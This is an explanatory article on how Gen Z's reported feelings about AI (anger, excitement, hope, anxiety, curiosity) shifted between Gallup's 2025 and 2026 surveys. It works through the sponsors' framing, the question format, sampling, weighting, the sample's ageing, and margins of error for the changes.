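# How Gen Z's Feelings About AI Changed Between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 Surveys

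## The two Gallup surveys and what they reported

In March 2025, and again about a year later, the American polling company Gallup asked young people in the United States how artificial intelligence makes them feel. In the second survey, more said it makes them angry, fewer said it makes them excited or hopeful, and about as many as before said it makes them anxious. Gallup published the first results in *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* and the second in *The AI Paradox* (2026).

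Both surveys cover Generation Z (Gen Z), Americans born from 1997 to 2012, who were 13 to 28 years old at the first survey and 14 to 29 at the second. Both are about generative AI, which Gallup defined for the 2026 study as technology that can create new content from a user's instructions, for tasks such as writing, brainstorming or making images. In 2025, Gallup gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as examples.

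### Who ran the surveys, and when

Gallup partnered with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures on both surveys. The foundation is a charity led by descendants of Walmart founder Sam Walton, and GSV is a venture capital firm that invests in education companies. The two commissioned the 2026 survey, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The 74, a nonprofit education news site, discloses in the story that it also receives money from the foundation.

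The surveys belong to a research series called Voices of Gen Z. Gallup and the foundation began it in September 2023 by launching a panel to track this generation's feelings and behavior over time (Gallup, 2023). The main survey in the series is annual, now in its fourth year, and covers school, wellbeing and the passage into adulthood. The partners also publish reports on single topics, including the two AI reports. Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation* research hub lists others on topics such as rural youth and careers that don't require a college degree. The 2026 AI survey had different respondents from that year's annual survey and ended almost three months before the annual survey began.

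Gallup ran the first survey from March 6 to 13, 2025, and the partners published the results on April 8. It ran the second just under a year later, from February 24 to March 4, 2026, and the results came out on April 9. (The foundation's web page for the 2026 press release has April 8 at the top and April 9 in the text.)

The respondents came through the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 US adults who have agreed to answer Gallup's surveys. Gallup started the panel in 2004 and recruits people at random by postal address or telephone number, so nobody can sign up on their own. Teenagers too young to join took part through a parent who was a member.

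Gallup questioned only a sample of Gen Z, so every percentage in the two reports has a margin of sampling error, which is how far it may plausibly lie from the true figure. At the 95% confidence level, the margin was plus or minus 2.4 percentage points in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026, when Gallup had fewer than half as many respondents. In 2026, 31% said AI makes them angry, so the true figure is plausibly between about 27% and 35%. That range covers only sampling error, and Gallup warns that question wording and the practical difficulties of surveying can add other errors.

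### The headline figures

Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me" and ended with an emotion. The table gives the percentage who chose "agree" or "strongly agree" for each emotion.

| Emotion | 2025 | 2026 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 | +2% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 | −39% |
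| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 | −33% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 | +41% |
| Curious | not asked | 49% | – | – |

In 2025, anxiety was only 5 points more common than excitement, and anger was the least common of the four emotions. A year later, anxiety led excitement by 20 points, and anger had become more common than both excitement and hopefulness. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher and a lead author of the 2026 report, told Walsh (2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*) that good and bad feelings had roughly balanced in 2025, but anger and anxiety were now the most prevalent emotions.

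That last remark holds only for the four emotions in both surveys. In 2026 Gallup added a fifth, curiosity, which came out ahead of anxiety and anger. Nearly half of Gen Z said that AI makes them curious. There is no 2025 figure to compare this with, so it has no bearing on the claim that feelings have soured. But a news story about how young people feel now will sound gloomier than the survey results if it leaves curiosity out.

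The last two columns of the table show the same changes in percentage points, which measure the difference between two percentages, and as relative change, which divides that difference by the starting figure. Anger rose from 22% to 31%, or 9 points, meaning that 9 more out of every 100 respondents agreed that they felt angry. Because 9 is about 41% of 22, it would also be accurate to report that the share of angry young people grew by about two fifths. Excitement fell from 36% to 22%, a drop of 14 points, or about 39% of the 2025 share.

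Which emotion seems to have changed most depends on the unit. Excitement changed clearly more in percentage points, while anger changed slightly more in relative terms, but only because so few people were angry to begin with. Relative figures also depend on which side of the question is counted. The share who agreed that AI makes them angry rose 9 points, from 22% to 31%. The share who did *not* agree fell by the same 9 points, from 78% to 69%, but that is a relative fall of less than 12%. Gallup also publishes whole percentages, so its 22% could be anything from 21.5% to 22.5%. Allowing for rounding in both years, the relative rise in anger could be as low as 36% or as high as 47%. Points are the steadier unit here, and Gallup uses them.

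### Use of AI barely moved

Gallup also asked how often respondents use AI in their daily lives. In 2025, 19% said daily and 28% said weekly, so 47% used it at least once a week. In 2026, 22% said daily and 29% said weekly, for a total of 51%. Another 11% used it monthly in 2026, and 20% used it once every few months. The share who never used it fell from 21% to 19%.

Use rose by 4 points, mostly among daily users, while excitement fell by 14. The survey did not detect young people giving up AI as they soured on it. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Hrynowski interprets the flat figure as reluctant acceptance that the technology will stay. That may be right, though a question about how often people use AI cannot show why they use it.

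The subtitle of the 2026 report, "More Exposure, Less Confidence Among Gen Z", doesn't quite fit these numbers. Exposure grew most clearly at school, where the share of K-12 students who could access AI tools from a school computer rose from 36% to 49%.

### One survey, several descriptions

Gallup's report calls weekly use "essentially unchanged" and the overall pattern of use "statistically similar to 2025". Its news article, *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026), is similarly calm and opens with "a steady 51%". The Walton Family Foundation's press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), instead describes the same 4-point increase as growth that "has slowed to a crawl".

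By Gallup's account, the survey gives no good reason to think that use changed at all, whereas the foundation's account is that use is still growing, but more slowly than before. Showing that growth has slowed takes at least three readings, and the report and the release each give only two. Gallup's description of use as "plateauing" has the same weakness. Gallup does compare its findings with the wider economy, where workers' access to AI rose by 50% in 2025 and the share of working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. But those figures describe workplaces and hours, and Gallup's question is about how many days a person uses AI. Someone who already used it every day could double the time they spend on it and still give the same answer.

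The change in tone is clearer in comparison with the previous year's press release. The Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025) described Gen Z as "diving headfirst into the AI era" when 47% used AI weekly. In 2026, when 51% did, adoption was described as something that "stagnates".

In its 2026 release, the Walton Family Foundation reported the numbers correctly but also described the emotions in stronger words than the numbers support. It wrote that 31% of Gen Z feel "outright anger" and put "resentment" in the headline, though Gallup's statement used neither term. The 31% includes everyone who chose plain "agree" next to the word "angry", and some of them may have felt only irritation.

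The headline's claim that workplace fears are mounting has firmer support in the survey. Among Gen Z workers, 48% said in 2026 that the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% in 2025. The 2025 report gives 36%, probably because its chart covers Gen Z adults, while the 2026 chart covers only those with jobs. The one-point difference doesn't materially change the result.

The Walton Family Foundation also published two gentler accounts of the same survey on the day of the press release. *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026) leads with the 78% of students who think AI should have a place in the classroom, and does not mention anger. *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026) reports the rise in anger alongside a call for guidance from schools, but its introduction describes a generation that is "increasingly anxious". Anxiety was the only one of the four emotions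 that stayed about the same, at 41% in 2025 and 42% in 2026.

Journalists mostly drew on the release's findings about emotions rather than its account of use. Axios described use as "largely unchanged", while The 74 reported "only a slight increase" in use and said Gen Z was "downright mad" at AI.

### What the sponsors have at stake

The Walton Family Foundation funds work to improve education, and it argues on its pages about this survey that schools should teach students to use AI under clear rules. GSV Ventures has a financial interest in the subject. Its *GSV Impact* reports a portfolio of 82 companies, all part of a strategy of investing in learning "From Pre-K to Gray". One of the firm's investment themes, "Robo-Ed", is the use of AI to widen access to education and speed up learning. GSV also helps run a large education-industry conference, the ASU+GSV Summit, which scheduled a session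 on the survey five days after publication. The Summit's listing for the session, *The AI Paradox* (2026), advertises "a striking paradox".

Nothing in the published material suggests that the sponsors' interests influenced the percentages. Neither sponsor appears to gain from young people being angry at AI, and a sharp drop in excitement is, if anything, awkward for a firm that backs AI products for classrooms. Gallup, which has its own reputation to protect, collected the answers.

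Those interests deserve more attention when it comes to the advice. In 2025 Jason Horne, a GSV partner quoted by the Walton Family Foundation, responded to the finding on anxiety by calling for "real training, clear policies and opportunities to lead". In 2026, with the mood much worse, Gallup recommended that employers and teachers prioritize "structured, purposeful AI engagement" and called the spread of AI access in schools encouraging. Someone could also conclude from the same figures that schools should slow down, but the report does not include that option in its recommendations.

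## How the emotions were asked about and scored

For each statement beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me", Gallup offered five answers: strongly agree, agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree, or strongly disagree. The headline results combine the first two into a single "agree" share. The 69% who did not agree in 2026 that AI makes them angry chose one of the other three answers, so they may have been anywhere from undecided to not angry at all.

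### What the agree share leaves out

Combining the answers this way makes the results easy to report but loses information. The agree share changes only when someone crosses the line between "neither" and "agree". Someone who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree", or from "strongly disagree" to "neither", has become angrier, but the share stays the same.

The table below shows how much this can hide. The splits are invented, but the agree shares match Gallup's 22% and 31% for anger.

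| Answer to "makes me angry" | Starting point | Narrow shift | Broad shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Agree | 16% | 25% | 17% |
| Neither | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| Disagree | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Strongly disagree | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| **Agree share** | **22%** | **31%** | **31%** |

In the narrow shift, 9 in every 100 people move from "neither" to "agree" and nobody else changes. In the broad shift, the share who strongly agree that they feel angry more than doubles, and fewer people disagree. Gallup's headline figure would be the same in both cases. But if answers are scored from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", the average rises from 2.60 to 2.69 in the narrow shift and about three times as much, to 2.89, in the broad one.

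Gallup charted all five answers for 2026 but only the share who agreed for 2025, so an outsider can't tell whether answers about anger shifted across the whole scale or only part of it. Gallup's statement in the 2026 report that negative emotions "have intensified" goes further than the published comparison supports. More people said they were angry, but they may not have been angrier than the people who said so in 2025.

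The same gap affects the other emotions. Anxiety looks flat at 41% and 42%, but it could have deepened if many people moved from "agree" to "strongly agree". Excitement could have fallen because people moved from "agree" to "neither", as might happen when a new technology becomes ordinary, or because they moved all the way to "disagree", which would be a much sharper change. Gallup's chart of feelings has no "don't know" answer, so "neither" probably includes people who don't care, people who feel torn and people who have never thought about it.

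### One person, several feelings

Respondents rated each emotion separately, so the same person can count toward several of the percentages. The percentages who agreed with each of the five emotions in 2026 add up to 162%, so respondents agreed with about 1.6 emotions on average.

Later work at Gallup supports asking about each feeling separately. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers tested a question on whether AI's future made people more hopeful or more worried, and many interviewees resisted choosing. One woman in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A man in South Africa was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but also feared that AI would kill people. Gallup dropped the either/or question and used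 a separate yes/no question for each feeling in its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries.

In its 2025 report on Gen Z, Gallup also published how the four emotions combined:

- 26% felt only positive emotions (excited, hopeful or both).
- 30% felt only negative emotions (anxious, angry or both).
- 17% felt at least one of each.
- 27% felt none of the four.

The second and third groups add up to 47% who felt at least one negative emotion. The separate shares for anxiety (41%) and anger (22%) add up to 63%, which is 16 points higher because people who felt both are counted twice. So nearly three quarters of angry respondents (16 of the 22 points) were also anxious, though Gallup rounds its figures and the true proportion in its sample could be anywhere from about 65% to 80%. About 6% of Gen Z was angry without being anxious, and about 25% was anxious without being angry.

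The two positive emotions also add up to 63% in 2025, equal to the negative pair. In 2026 the positive pair adds up to 40% and the negative pair to 73%. The positive total fell by 23 points and the negative total rose by 10, so by this measure the mood worsened mostly through a loss of enthusiasm.

Gallup did not publish how many people reported each combination of emotions in 2026, so the published totals don't show whether anxious young people had become angry as well or negative feelings had spread to people who previously had none. If all 9 points of extra anger came from people who were also anxious, about 25% of Gen Z would feel both emotions and 48% would feel at least one negative emotion, almost the same as in 2025. If all the extra anger came from people who were not anxious, the share with at least one negative emotion would be 57%.

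Among people who never use AI, Gallup found that 60% were anxious and 59% were angry in 2026. Those figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of non-users must have felt both.

### Which feelings come out on top

Curiosity is the most common of the five emotions, at 49%, but Hrynowski left it out when he told Walsh that anger and anxiety are now the most prevalent. He also said that excitement and hopefulness are the least common, which is true even with curiosity included. "Now" fits anger better than anxiety, which already led in 2025.

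Gallup's report ranks curiosity first, calling it "the most strongly felt emotion of the five measured". But the figure is again the percentage who agreed they felt it, so it shows that curiosity was the most common of the five. A mild feeling can easily be more common than a strong one, and it takes less to make a person curious than angry. Curiosity may well have led in 2025 too, had Gallup asked about it.

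It is also unclear whether curiosity is a positive feeling about AI. Gallup groups it with excitement and hopefulness when it compares frequent users with everyone else, but a person can be curious about something they dread. Among people who never use AI, 28% were curious about it, but only 4% were excited and 2% hopeful, so most of the curious non-users were neither excited nor hopeful. The Walton Family Foundation describes Gen Z as "curious and cautious in equal measure", which is a fair summary of the 49% who were curious and the 42% who were anxious, if "cautious" means anxious. It doesn't show whether the same people felt both.

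### The pull toward agreeing

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, a tendency researchers call acquiescence bias. Agree/disagree questions are especially prone to it. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* puts the share of such respondents at roughly 10%, and notes that agreeing takes less thought than engaging with the question.

The size of the effect depends heavily on who is answering. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) asked people to judge political claims, such as the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. Half the people, chosen at random, saw the claim, and the other half saw its opposite, that he had *not*. If wording made no difference, the share accepting the claim would match the share rejecting its opposite. On an online platform with many careless or fraudulent respondents, the first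 share was about 12 points higher on average. On a better panel, the gap was about 5 points.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide to Gallup's surveys, since nobody can sign up for the Gallup Panel on their own, but it is only a rough one. People know their own feelings better than they know whom the pope endorsed, so their answers about feelings may be harder to sway. But many of Gallup's respondents were teenagers, and the *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of public school students in Brazil, found that students varied considerably in how readily they agreed with statements.

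Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, matters most for the levels of agreement in each survey. Every Gallup statement says that AI makes the respondent feel an emotion, so acquiescence would inflate the share who agree with each one. It would also inflate the share who reported both positive and negative emotions, which was 17% in 2025, because people with this tendency would agree with both "hopeful" and "anxious."

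Yes-saying is a much weaker explanation for the changes. If it added 3 points to every emotion in both years, the true figures for anger would be 19% and 28%, and the rise would still be 9 points. Even a change in yes-saying would push all the emotions in the same direction, whereas anger rose as excitement fell. If yes-saying added 3 points less in 2026 than in 2025, the true fall in excitement would be 11 points instead of 14, but the true rise in anger would be 12 instead of 9. Excitement led anger by 14 points in 2025 and trailed it by 9 in 2026, and a bias that affects both emotions equally cannot produce any of that 23-point swing.

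Gallup could have avoided the agree/disagree format and measured the strength of the feeling directly by asking how angry AI makes people, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". Researchers disagree about how much such rewording helps. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, cites several studies in which it gave better measurements, while *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that it improves the data. Cruz and colleagues recommend that researchers who must use agree/disagree questions randomly give some people the opposite statement, as they did in their own experiment.

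### Whether adding curiosity changed the other answers

The new fifth emotion is a more serious problem for the comparison, because it is a known difference between the two years. Questions can affect the answers to other questions near them, which researchers call a context effect. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Question order*, 82% of respondents said Democratic leaders should work with Republican leaders. Only 71% said so when the survey had first asked whether Republican leaders should work with President Obama.

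Adding "curious" in 2026 could have reduced agreement with "excited" and "hopeful" even if no one's feelings about AI had changed. In 2025, a student who found AI interesting but not thrilling had only "excited" and "hopeful" to express that. In 2026, the same student could agree with "curious", which fit better, and might then have seen no need to agree with "excited" as well.

How likely it is that adding "curious" changed the ratings of the other four emotions depends on where Gallup put it. Researchers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes, try to add new items at the end of an existing set so that people answer the old ones in the same context as before (Smith, 1988, *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*). If Gallup did this and showed the emotions one at a time, respondents had already rated the other four when they reached "curious",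 so it could not have influenced those ratings. It could have influenced them if it came earlier or if all five emotions appeared together on one screen.

Smith's results suggest that context effects are uncommon but hard to predict. He compared randomly assigned versions of the survey that placed many questions in different contexts. After he allowed for the sample design, about 3% of the 502 variables in the 1988 survey, and of the 442 in the 1989 survey, differed significantly between versions. He examined these and some previously suspected cases more closely, and judged that 11 or 12 questions had probably shown real effects. For instance, trust in other people was lower after three questions about controlling crime. The low rate is only limited reassurance about Gallup's survey, because context effects usually arise between related questions, and Gallup's items are closely related,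 with words such as "curious" and "excited" completing the same sentence.

Gallup's two reports don't give the order in which it asked about the emotions, or whether that order was randomized for each person. Both list the results from the most common emotion to the least, so the order of the results doesn't indicate the order of the questions. The reports also don't show which questions came just before. Besides adding curiosity in 2026, Gallup marked one of that year's questions about schools as new. Gallup could settle much of this by publishing the exact wording and sequence of its questions, as the Pew Research Center does with all its survey reports.

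The new item probably does not explain everything. It gives no obvious reason for anger to rise, and young people's views also worsened on questions that had no "agree" option and no new emotion to choose. Gallup asked whether AI would help or hurt their ability to come up with new ideas, on a scale from "help a lot" to "hurt a lot". The share expecting help fell from 42% to 31%. For finding accurate information, it fell from 43% to 37%. However, the share who expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information also fell, from 49% to 42%.

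Some of the 14-point fall in excitement could come from the new item, but the published results don't show how much. Gallup could measure this in its next survey by giving a random half of respondents the original four emotions and the other half all five. Of the changes between the two surveys, the rise in anger is the least likely to come from the new item.

### What respondents had in mind

The statements use the term "artificial intelligence", although both reports are about generative AI. In 2025, Gallup described this as AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to create new output. The 2026 definition is plainer and refers to creating content "based on what you tell it to do". Neither report says what definition, if any, respondents saw before they rated their feelings. The difference may not matter much, because when Lau and Nugroho asked their interviewees what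 AI meant to them, most talked about chatbots. But those interviewees also found an abstract definition more confusing than helpful, which is why the World Poll names specific tools instead. If Gallup gave young Americans different explanations in the two years, some of them may have had different kinds of AI in mind when they answered.

The anger result is also hard to interpret because Gallup didn't ask what people were angry about. Someone who agreed that AI makes them angry might have lost work to it, be tired of classmates cheating with it, or be angry at the companies that make it or a boss who insists that they use it. Hrynowski suggested to The 74 that students may feel AI is taking the jobs they trained for, and that distrust of social media may have spread to AI. He called the idea about jobs one of his "working theories", and Axios reports only that the anger "may be driven" by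 worse prospects for entry-level workers. The 31% figure isn't evidence for or against any of these explanations.

Someone can agree that "AI makes me angry" without feeling personally harmed. One British interviewee told Gallup's researchers, "I am not so worried for myself", but did worry about jobs for people early in their careers. A 28-year-old in a secure job could be angry about AI for the same reason.

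## Whether the two samples can be compared

Even if young people understood the question the same way in both years, the percentages could differ because Gallup heard from different kinds of people.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 13 to 28 | 14 to 29 |
| All respondents | 3,465 | 1,572 |
| Children reached through a parent | 1,460 (42%) | 695 (44%) |
| Adult panel members | 2,005 (58%) | 877 (56%) |
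| Still in K-12 school | 1,460 | 656 |
| No longer in K-12 school | 2,005 | 916 |

K-12 means kindergarten through 12th grade, though nobody in these surveys was younger than 13. Gallup ran both surveys online.

Gallup has not explained why the second sample is so much smaller. A smaller sample makes the percentages less precise but doesn't bias them. It would be more worrying if Gallup had invited as many people as before and only about half as many had answered. Neither report gives the number of invitations, but the number of children fell by 52% and the number of adults by 56%, and such an even drop looks more like a decision to run a smaller survey than a drop in responses.

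Gallup's 2025 "students" may include some recent graduates, though probably too few to matter much. For that year, Gallup gives 1,460 both as the number of children reached through parents and as the number still in school. The two numbers differ in 2026 because at least 39 of the teenagers reached through parents had already left school. The 2025 match may be a coincidence, or Gallup may have counted everyone reached through a parent as a student.

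### How adults join the panel

Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but most never join. Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10% and the response rate for a typical week-long survey of members at about 40%. Together, these rates suggest that about 4 in every 100 people Gallup first approaches would answer a given survey, and fewer after accounting for members who have quit.

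Members under 30 quit more often than average, as do Black and Hispanic members and people with no education beyond high school. Gallup tries to make up for this by mailing some invitations to households likely to include an adult under 30, and by paying more to groups that tend not to respond. The average payment is about $5.

Since about 2012, Gallup has mostly recruited only one adult per household. If a 22-year-old lives with two parents, usually only one of the three can join, so the panel may have too few young adults who live at home. The online format also excludes some members. Gallup says about 80,000 of the panel's roughly 100,000 members can receive a web survey by email, though the others are probably mostly older people.

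### How teenagers take part

Gallup reached teenagers through panel members with a child aged 18 or younger at home. In a separate 2023 project, the *U.S. Parenting Survey*, Gallup asked parents of teenagers for permission to survey the child with the next birthday, and 1,580 teenagers completed the survey. The birthday rule stops parents from choosing the child who is most talkative or most interested in computers. Gallup doesn't say in its AI reports whether it used the same rule.

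Other pollsters disclose more about this step. Pew Research Center, which also reaches teenagers through parents on its panel, says it picks one teenager at random when a household has several. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, emails and texts teenagers directly once a parent has consented, so it can be more confident that the teenager is the one answering.

A child who answers at home may also worry that a parent will see the answers. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a review, cites several studies in which teenagers admitted less drinking and drug use when a parent was present. *Examining the Survey Setting Effect on Current E-Cigarette Use Estimates* found that high school students who took a national tobacco survey at school were more likely to report vaping than those who took it at home. Privacy may explain the difference, but being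 around classmates could also have affected both their answers and their vaping.

This effect is probably weaker in Gallup's surveys, because saying that AI makes you angry is not very embarrassing. It matters more for questions about cheating. Hrynowski told Walsh that Gallup asked about classmates' misuse of AI because students might not admit to their own.

A bias that was the same in both years would largely cancel out, but the survey procedure may have changed. For 2026, Gallup lists a sample of 695 parents alongside the 695 children, and it compares the children's use of AI with their parents' use. It lists no parent sample for 2025. If parents answered questions about AI just before their children did in 2026 but not in 2025, some families in the 2026 survey may have discussed AI before the children answered.

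Even so, children make up only about a third of the results after weighting, which is too little for this to explain much. A rise in their anger alone would have to exceed 25 points to raise the overall figure by 9.

### What weighting can and cannot fix

Gallup weights the answers, counting some people more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose men make up 40% of respondents but 51% of the generation. Each man's answer would count about 1.28 times (51 divided by 40), and each woman's about 0.82 times (49 divided by 60). If 25% of the men and 35% of the women were angry, the overall figure would be 31% before weighting and 30% after it.

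Gallup uses a method called raking to match the sample to the population on several characteristics. It starts with weights that reflect each person's chance of selection, then adjusts them for one characteristic after another until the sample matches on all of them.

Gallup doesn't list the characteristics it used to weight the two AI surveys. The Walton Family Foundation's *Voices of Gen Z Study* (2026), the annual report in the same series, lists its own as gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The population figures come from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Gallup probably weighted the AI surveys in much the same way.

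Weighting can correct a shortage of young men or Southerners, but it can correct a shortage of people who like AI only if liking AI is correlated with one of the six listed characteristics. The two samples could therefore match the country on all six and still differ from each other in their attitudes.

The difference in response rates would have to be large, though. Suppose 22% of Gen Z was still angry in 2026 and the rise to 31% came entirely from who chose to answer. If angry people and everyone else had been equally likely to respond in 2025, angry people would have to be about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else to respond in 2026. With an overall response rate of 40%, about 56% of angry people and 35% of the rest would have answered. To explain the drop in excitement the same way, excited people would have to be only about half as likely to respond as everyone else. Such a large shift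 in one year seems unlikely among people who had already agreed to take Gallup's surveys.

The figures on AI use are also evidence against the idea that the 2026 sample had lost many AI enthusiasts. Such a loss should have lowered the share of daily users, but that share rose from 19% to 22%. In 2026, 44% of daily users were excited about AI and 18% were angry, compared with 4% and 59% of people who never use it, so the rise in daily use should have slightly improved overall feelings. If 3 in every 100 people had gone from never using AI to using it daily, and had taken on the feelings of daily users, excitement would have risen and anger fallen by about 1 percentage point each.

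### A generation that is a year older

Gallup surveyed the same generation in both years, so the population it sampled was a year older in 2026. Many surveys instead compare people in a fixed age range, such as 18 to 29, each year. Gallup's results could therefore change simply because people feel differently about AI as they grow up.

The published ages don't fit the birth years of 1997 to 2012 perfectly. Someone born in November 2012 was still 12 during the first survey and 13 during the second. But both surveys took place at about the same time of year, so the mismatch hardly affects the comparison.

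Anxiety about AI seemed to vary with age. In 2025, 53% of Gen Z adults said AI made them anxious, compared with 21% of K-12 students, according to the Walton Family Foundation. That 32-point gap was wider than the 26-point gap between people who never used AI (55%) and daily users (29%). Some of the age gap could come from how Gallup reached the two groups, since most students took part through a parent and adults took part on their own.

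The same figures show how much students counted in the overall result. If their share of the weighted sample is *s*, then:

21*s* + 53(1 − *s*) = 41

This gives *s* = 12/32, or 37.5%. Because Gallup rounds its percentages, the true share could be anywhere from about 34% to 41%. Gen Z covers 16 birth years, and about six of them were still in school in early 2025, which also gives about 37.5% if the birth years are of equal size. The Walton Family Foundation's *Voices of Gen Z Study* (2025) implies a student share of about 36%, since 84% of students, 73% of adults and 77% of all respondents in its May 2025 survey expected a great future.

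By the second AI survey, one more class had finished high school and no younger children had joined the generation. The student share should therefore have fallen by about one sixteenth of the generation, or 6 points, to roughly 31%. The published 2026 figures are too coarse to confirm this. K-12 Dive (2026), an education news site, reported that 74% of students and 83% of adults thought AI was likely to make learning harder. Combined with the overall figure of 80%, this implies a student share of about 33%. The figures for weekly use (56% of students, 48% of adults and 51% overall) imply 37.5%. Allowing for rounding, both are compatible with 31%.

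Suppose that 6 in every 100 people moved from the student group to the adult group, and that each group stayed as anxious as before. Overall anxiety would rise by 6% of the 32-point gap, or about 2 points, from 41% to 43%. The actual figure in 2026 was 42%, so ageing could account for the entire one-point rise.

The ageing of the sample could not account for the rise in anger. Gallup published only an overall figure for anger in 2025, but it's possible to calculate the largest effect ageing could have had. If no students were angry, the 22% of respondents who were angry would all have been adults. Adults made up 62.5% of the sample, so about 35% of them would have been angry. Moving 6 in every 100 people from the student group to the adult group would then add about 2 points. Ageing would lower the figures for the two positive emotions most if everyone who was excited or hopeful was still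 in school.

| Emotion | Actual change in points | Most that a 6-point shift from students to adults could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | +9 | +2 |
| Excited | −14 | −6 |
| Hopeful | −9 | −4 |

The true effect of ageing was probably much smaller than these limits, at least for the positive emotions. The effect on excitement would reach its limit only if 96% of students and no adults had been excited in 2025. The shift would have added only 6 points of anger even if every adult and no student had been angry, which the 22% overall figure for anger rules out.

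This calculation treats all adults alike, although a 28-year-old may feel differently from a 19-year-old. A simpler argument doesn't need that assumption. Both surveys include people aged 14 to 28, so the only difference in age is that the second has 29-year-olds where the first had 13-year-olds. Each of those ages is about one sixteenth of the generation. If people of each age felt the same as people that age had a year earlier, this swap could change the overall result by 6 points at most, and only if every 29-year-old were angry and no 13-year-old were.

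The Bentley-Gallup survey, a separate poll of American adults, showed a similar shift among respondents in the same age range both times. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of 18- to 29-year-olds thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. However, this question measured opinion rather than emotion.

Ageing is a bigger problem for comparisons among students alone. The 2025 sample included 13-year-old students, but the 2026 sample did not. In 2025, 41% of middle school students used AI weekly, compared with 53% of high school students, so a rise in use among students could come partly from the youngest ones no longer being in the sample. Gallup avoided this problem in the classroom trends chart in its 2026 annual report by including only students aged 14 to 19 in every year. It doesn't mention doing so for the student trends in its AI report.

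### Whether the same people answered twice

Some people may have answered both surveys, but Gallup hasn't published how many. According to the Walton Family Foundation, Gallup's 2024 annual survey asked parents whose child had taken part in 2023 to have the same child answer again, even if the child had turned 19. Gallup doesn't mention such a request in either AI report. In the 2026 AI survey, the children it reached through parents were all 18 or younger, so it apparently didn't keep those who had turned 19.

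Some overlap is still likely because Gallup keeps returning to the same panel. By August 2026 it had run 14 surveys in the series, including two between the AI surveys, in May 2025 (3,793 respondents) and December 2025 (2,436 respondents). The December survey appears in another report in the series, the Walton Family Foundation's *Voices of Gen Z Study* (2026) on careers that help others.

If some people answered both surveys, the comparison would still be valid, and usually more precise, because less of the difference between the years would come from having different people in each sample. The main drawback is that taking a survey can change how people answer the next one. Someone who answered questions about the risks of AI in 2025 might have paid more attention to the subject afterwards and become angrier than someone Gallup had never surveyed.

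With repeat respondents, Gallup could also count how many people went from excited to angry and how many stopped being excited without becoming angry. Those counts can't be worked out from two overall percentages.

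## Whether the changes are larger than sampling error

Even if nobody's feelings had changed, the two surveys would give slightly different percentages, because each reaches different people by chance. The published margins of error, 2.4 points in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026, apply to each survey separately. The margin for a change between the surveys is larger than either of these, because chance affects both percentages.

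Weekly AI use rose from 47% to 51%. That four-point rise is larger than either survey's margin of error, but this isn't enough to show a real increase, because the 2025 figure could be a little low and the 2026 figure a little high. Adding the two margins, to get 6 points, sets too strict a test, because both surveys are unlikely to miss by that much in opposite directions.

*The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, by the political scientist Charles Franklin (2002), gives the correct method for two independent samples, which amounts to squaring their margins of error, adding the squares and taking the square root. For Gallup's surveys, that is √(2.4² + 3.6²), or about 4.3 points. The rise in weekly use is just under this, which fits Gallup's description of use as "statistically similar". In a very similar example from Franklin, approval of President George W. Bush fell from 36% to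 32% between two polls in early 2007, each with a margin of 3.1 points. The margin for the change was about 4.2 points, so the fall was not quite large enough to rule out chance.

The journalism institute Poynter teaches reporters a shortcut for judging whether a change between two polls is significant, meaning too large to put down to sampling error. A change of more than 1.5 times each poll's margin of error almost always is, and a change smaller than either margin probably isn't. For Gallup's surveys, the upper threshold is 5.4 points. Excitement, hopefulness and anger all changed by more than that, while anxiety changed by less than either margin. The full calculation also gives a plausible range for the size of each change.

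### Effective sample size

The 4.3-point margin applies to percentages near 50%, where sampling error is greatest. Pollsters usually publish this largest margin, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). The margin for anger is smaller, because 22% and 31% are further from 50%. Calculating it requires each survey's effective sample size, which measures how much information the sample contains and is smaller than the number of respondents.

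A simple random sample of 3,465 people would have a margin of error of 1.7 points, but Gallup reports 2.4. For 1,572 people, the margin would be 2.5 points, but Gallup reports 3.6. Much of the difference comes from weighting. When some answers count several times as much as others, the result depends heavily on fewer people, so chance differences in who was sampled affect it more.

The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. In an example from the polling firm Langer Research's online calculator, *MoE Machine*, 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5 give an effective sample of 667.

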